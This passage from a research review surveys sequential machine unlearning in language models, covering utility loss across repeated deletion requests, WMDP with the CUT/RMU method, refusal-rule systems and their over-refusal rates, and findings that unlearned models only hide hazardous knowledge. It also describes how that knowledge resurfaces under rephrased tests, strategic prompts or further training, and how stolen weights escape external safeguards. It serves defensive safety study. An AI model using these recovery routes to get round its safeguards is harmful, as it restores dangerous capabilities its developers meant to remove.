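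That can't be the whole explanation, because the test on real people used a different rule, which combined utility with the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that the model no longer guessed. By that measure, the untouched model would score about 0.40, while the best of the 12 ALKN settings scored about 0.25. This suggests that the search needed gentler settings or that ALKN doesn't suit this model.

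In the test by Xu and colleagues, ALKN's score fell gradually, from 0.80 after 60 requests to 0.62 after 300, so collapse isn't inevitable. But each of these teams was proposing its own method and ranked it first overall. For FIT and COP, the only results covered here come from their developers.

### Does forgetting itself stay reliable?

A company also needs each deletion to work and to last. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that models can gradually lose the ability to forget, which they call *plasticity collapse*. They tested five methods on two image classifiers, VGG-16-BN and PreResNet-110. In some runs, later requests removed less. In others, information deleted earlier came back without anyone reintroducing the data.

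When each request covered a random 1% of the training images, accuracy on the images the model was last asked to forget was about 33% higher, on average, than when the same methods handled a single request. When each request covered a whole class of images, a method called SalUn forgot the classes well at first, but the model later became able to recognize most of the classes from requests 35 to 60 again.

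One explanation is that similar requests keep pushing the weights in the same directions. A proof for a linear model shows that movement along these shared directions can grow exponentially with the number of requests. To remain stable, training must avoid those directions, which weakens new deletions, or push back along them, which undoes old ones. The proof covers only the growth, and the link to these two failures is an interpretation. In the experiments, updates did shrink as forgetting got worse.

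It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which Shi and colleagues did not test. Their measure also treats lower accuracy on the forget set as better, but a model retrained without those randomly chosen images would still recognise many of them. Some of the higher accuracy that counts as failure could therefore reflect less over-unlearning.

In the language-model experiments of Wuerkaixi and colleagues, by contrast, the model forgot the data in later requests more thoroughly, as expected under cascading degradation. Under gradient ascent with retain-set training, the overlap between the model's output and the answers it was meant to forget was 0.57 for the first group of authors and 0.10 for the fifth, even though the researchers halved the learning rate after each request. COP, however, could make later deletions fail once its protected directions fill a layer.

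Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, suggest that deleted knowledge may also return because, when unlearning suppresses the parts of a network that produce an answer, other parts start producing it. Their method, TFR-Net, leaves the weights fixed and turns individual channels (single outputs within a layer) up or down. It suppresses channels that repeatedly matter for forget requests and partly restores dormant ones that help with the retain set. If the retain loss rises too far, it cancels the whole update.

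The evidence comes from 20 requests of eight examples each on LLaMA-7B. By requests 16 to 20, only a small share of the most relevant channels were those most relevant to the first request. But each request contained different examples, so the relevant channels could have changed without any old knowledge returning. On all three datasets, TFR-Net's accuracy on the forget set was lower after the last request than its average over the run, so the deleted material did not generally return.

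Belieni and colleagues' cumulative forgetting scores are more direct evidence. None of the four standard methods showed an overall rise in recall of deleted answers on TOFU. On the 3B model, overlap with the deleted answers fell from 0.36 to 0.21 for NPO and from 0.52 to 0.36 for SimNPO. The original model's overlap on the same growing set of questions fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, so easier questions explain little of the drop. A ruined model doesn't explain SimNPO's drop either, since its utility was still 0.554. However, the sequence had only five requests, and Shi and colleagues saw deleted material return after dozens.

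### Starting again from the original weights

The simplest alternative is to avoid unlearning in sequence. Ren and colleagues describe unlearning the entire accumulated forget set each time, which means going back to the original model and removing everything in one batch. That way, the model carries no damage from earlier rounds and the new target hasn't already been partly erased. The matched comparison by Wuerkaixi and colleagues supports this approach, since one batch did much less harm than a sequence.

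Unlearning all requests together from the original model requires the company to keep that model and the text of every past request, which is the material people asked it to delete. Wuerkaixi and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and Belieni and colleagues design COP assuming that earlier forget sets are no longer available. The batch also grows with each request, and in MUSE the largest batch did the most damage. The company also has to repeat any training it has done since the original version.

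The computation grows with the square of the number of requests. If all requests are the same size, 20 of them mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 requests' worth of text instead of 20. For 300 requests the figure is 45,150, about 150 times as much as unlearning them in sequence. Ren and colleagues cite work in which a random 5% of the forget set did about as well as all of it, which would reduce the computation considerably. Batching requests within the legal deadline would reduce the number of runs.

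## What does this imply for removing hazardous knowledge?

Almost all the evidence on repeated unlearning comes from experiments on harmless text. MUSE used news articles and Harry Potter, and most later experiments used TOFU's invented authors. A developer may also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and may recognise more of it as dangerous after the model is in use. It is unclear whether utility would fall in the same way, because most experiments on hazardous knowledge involve a single round of unlearning.

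### WMDP and its unlearning method

Li and colleagues built WMDP in 2024, when developers kept most tests of hazardous capabilities private. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field. They wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms a component of the hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to produce.

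The public questions leave out anything the experts considered sensitive, so a low score might not mean the model lacks the most dangerous knowledge. To check this, the researchers tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning.

Their unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), was first called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). The details and scores here are for CUT. Gradient ascent and NPO work on the probability of the next token, whereas CUT works on activations, the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. The researchers give the original model the prompt "You are a novice at penetration testing" and then the same sentence with "an expert". Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a direction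 $v$ that points from expertise towards ignorance. They repeat this for other keywords and train the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\big\|h_\theta(x)-\big(h_0(x)+c\,v\big)\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $h_0(x)$ and $h_\theta(x)$ are the activations of the original model and the model being trained at one chosen layer, $F$ is the forget set, and $R$ is the retain set. The first term moves activations on hazardous text in the novice direction by a set distance, which $c$ controls. The second term keeps activations on retain-set text near their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss can't fall below zero, so CUT has a definite target, which gradient ascent lacks.

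| Accuracy (%) | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The newer method was a clear advance in 2024. Of the three older methods the researchers tried on Zephyr, the one that removed the most biology knowledge still left accuracy at 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and it lowered the MMLU score more than the newer method did.

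Zephyr largely kept its MMLU scores in college biology and computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply, which the MMLU averages don't show. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which did little to keep CUT from removing related knowledge. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and security text, but CUT worked better without them, because text so close to the forget set could teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

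The researchers alternated biology and cybersecurity updates in a single run, so the table covers only one batch and doesn't show the effect of a second or third request. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

### How a hazard differs from a personal-data request

Unlearning a hazardous field has to generalise from samples, because nobody can supply all the text that makes up the field the way a novelist can supply the exact text she wants removed. Li and colleagues therefore trained on biology papers and documents from GitHub, a code-sharing site, rather than on the WMDP questions, and then tested whether the model could still answer those questions.

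Hazardous knowledge also overlaps with legitimate work. A vaccine researcher needs virology, and a security team has to understand attacks to stop them. When a developer deletes a novel, a model retrained without it is a reasonable standard for utility. But a model retrained without virology papers would be bad at virology, including the parts the developer wants to keep. Some of the lost utility therefore comes from how broadly the developer defined the hazard, and a better algorithm wouldn't recover it.

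New requests are likely to resemble old ones, too. If a developer removes knowledge about one group of pathogens and later about another, both requests will involve much of the same biology. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that similar requests did more harm in sequence than dissimilar ones. A series of virology requests could therefore be worse than the TOFU results suggest, though nobody has tested this on hazardous knowledge.

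In other ways the developer has an easier task. It decides what goes on the list and when, and no individual is waiting for a reply within a month. Xu and colleagues warn that attackers could flood a company with deletion requests to wreck its model, but attackers can't do this if only the developer can change the list.

The developer may also be able to keep the forget set. Privacy law may forbid this for personal data, but that restriction wouldn't apply to published biology papers. If so, the developer could restart unlearning from the original weights each time the list changes. The computation would be manageable if changes were rare. For example, eight equal-sized additions over two years would mean processing 36 additions' worth of text instead of 8.

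Restarting is less attractive if the combined set becomes very large, because the largest batch did the most damage in MUSE and a set covering several fields would overlap with more legitimate work. The developer would also have to guard the set, since a well-organised collection of the most dangerous material could be useful to an attacker.

Restarting doesn't change weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the old copies, and someone who wants the hazardous knowledge has a reason to keep one. For a model with public weights, only removal before release offers any protection.

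### Sequential tests on harmful content

GPT-4o generated the harmful items in Xu and colleagues' 300-request test from prompts designed to comply with OpenAI's usage policies, and the models learned them only in extra training shortly before unlearning. The test is therefore a poor guide to removing hazardous biology, which a model learns from many sources during its original training and links to other knowledge. The results also combine harmful content with two other kinds, so they don't show whether harmful content was harder to remove or whether removing it did more damage to the models.

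Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, came closer. They handled WMDP's biology, cybersecurity and chemistry material as three successive requests, using refusal rules that leave the model's weights alone. The system works as follows:

1. For each request, it groups the examples by topic. An embedding model converts each example into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things lie close together.
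2. A language model looks at some examples from each group and writes a refusal rule in plain English. The system keeps the rule and the group's central point, and discards the examples.
3. When a user asks a question, the system measures how far it lies from the nearest central points. If it is far away, the model answers normally.
4. If it is close, a language model reads the nearest rules and decides whether one of them really applies. If so, the user gets a refusal.

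After all three requests, the system running on Qwen3-14B refused 96.0% of biology questions, 94.3% of cybersecurity questions and 95.3% of chemistry questions, and 3.3% of MMLU questions. On Llama-3-8B it refused 93.4% to 97.1% of the questions in each field and 3.1% of MMLU questions. A simpler filter, which asked a language model whether each question belonged to the forbidden field, refused only 33% to 76% of WMDP questions but many more MMLU questions (28.4% on Qwen and 14.5% on Llama).

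Adding a rule changes neither the model's weights nor the existing rules, so rules can accumulate without the damage seen in sequential unlearning. The order of requests doesn't affect the final set of rules, and the developer can reverse a request by deleting its rules. The model stays as capable as before, so the system loses utility only when it wrongly refuses harmless questions.

The rules could still affect one another a little, because the system reads only the nearest few and a new rule might displace an older one. New central points also bring more questions close enough for the second check. Three requests are too few to show much of either effect, though Pan and Wang report that the method also works over longer sequences.

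The low refusal rate on MMLU is less reassuring than it looks because virology and computer security are only two of the test's 57 subjects. If all subjects had the same number of questions, a system could refuse every question in those two and still refuse just 3.5% of the test, though a hospital virologist might find it useless.

Rules also offer no protection once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Methods that adjust the model's activations while it answers have the same limit. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) turn the activations away from a forgotten topic whenever a question resembles it. Their system handled ten successive deletion requests on TOFU, but they acknowledge that the forgotten content stays in the weights and intend the method for models whose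 weights are private.

They also tried replacing the adjustment with an instruction to refuse. On a test with two forgotten authors, the forgetting score fell from 0.68 to 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model declined to answer but still assigned a high probability to the correct answer.

### Removed or only hidden?

Changing the weights would have a clear advantage over rules if it removed the knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined published models that others had put through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

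The usual WMDP test has the model choose A, B, C or D. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers themselves, without the letters. According to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual test.

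According to 凤凰网, the methods hid knowledge in two main ways. Some disrupted the model's processing whenever it read text about cybersecurity, including the methods that looked most successful on the usual test. Others, including gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, let the model work most of the way towards the answer, then suppressed the answer near the output.

This weakens one of the original arguments for CUT. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations. The probes did little better than chance, which they took as a sign that CUT did more than mask the knowledge. But a probe could also fail because unlearning scrambles the activations on hazardous questions while the facts remain in the weights.

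The counts are limited evidence, because nine of the 23 models did not keep most of their correct answers under the new test, and ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is easier than explaining how to carry out an attack. Still, other evidence points the same way. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that information was gone, but different questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. 凤凰网 also cites a 2024 paper by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, who found that further training could restore accuracy to 88% of its original level, even on facts that the training data did not reveal.

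Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO all reduced model utility over successive TOFU requests. If a developer used them on a growing list of hazards, each request might reduce the model's utility further and only suppress the hazardous knowledge. This inference combines different experiments, since the utility losses came from unlearning invented authors and the evidence that knowledge remains hidden came from cybersecurity models. The loss could be smaller for hazardous knowledge, or larger because that knowledge overlaps with legitimate science.

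Suppression may still be a useful extra barrier on hosted models, where attackers can't alter the weights. Li and colleagues used an automated attack to try to make Yi-34B answer one hazardous question from each of two fields. The attack succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but after CUT the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. However, a developer that hosts its model can also block answers with rules, which don't degrade the model. A developer that publishes its weights has more need to change the weights themselves, but suppression is least dependable there because attackers can modify the model.

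### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

Filtering hazardous text from the training data produces a model that never saw the forget set, which is what unlearning tries to imitate. It also avoids the damage caused by repeated unlearning updates. Earlier filters generally removed whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers filtered individual tokens instead, which reduced the unwanted capabilities by the same amount with less harm to other capabilities.

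Filtering became more effective as training compute increased. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted field. It was also ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method against attempts to restore the capability through further training. These models are far smaller than current frontier systems, but the trend with scale is encouraging.

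A filter can only catch what its designers recognise as hazardous before training starts. If a new threat comes to light afterwards, the developer has to wait for the next model or use another method. Filtering may also make a model harder to control, because a model that knows nothing about a danger may fail to recognise a request it should refuse. Li and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an attacker can restore the missing information by training the model on it. Filtering makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

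Anthropic has tested a compromise called GRAM, in which training directs the knowledge of each sensitive field into its own removable module. The larger test covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised dual-use code. Deleting a module removed the capability about as well as never training on the data, without reducing general performance. The resulting model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with a small amount of malicious data about as well as a model trained on filtered data did.

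Keeping each field's knowledge in its own module could suit a sequence of deletion requests, at least where the fields are separate. A developer could delete the virology module this year and the nuclear physics module next year without retraining the weights they share. The developer would still have to choose the fields before training, and deleting a module for all of virology would also remove useful knowledge. A newly recognised threat that involves several modules, or falls outside them, would bring back the original problem.

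### Safeguards around the model

Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could give most people the unlearned model and let approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, have the original. A developer could instead give everyone the same underlying model and vary the external safeguards, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for the general public and looser ones for approved organisations in those fields.

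This arrangement has a practical advantage over unlearning when the list of threats keeps growing, because the developer can update the safeguards for each new danger without changing the weights again. If the new rules block too much, the developer can loosen them, whereas an unlearned model may need repair or a restart. Approved access also lets some researchers avoid refusals that would hinder their work, although independent researchers and small hospitals may find it harder to get approval.

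External safeguards leave the knowledge in the model, so protection depends on catching hazardous requests, checking who gets the less restricted version and keeping the weights secure. Someone who stole the weights would get the hazardous knowledge without the safeguards. If that knowledge had been filtered out before training, the thief would still have to put it back. A developer that hosts its model can use both methods, filtering out known hazards before training and adding safeguards for those it discovers later.
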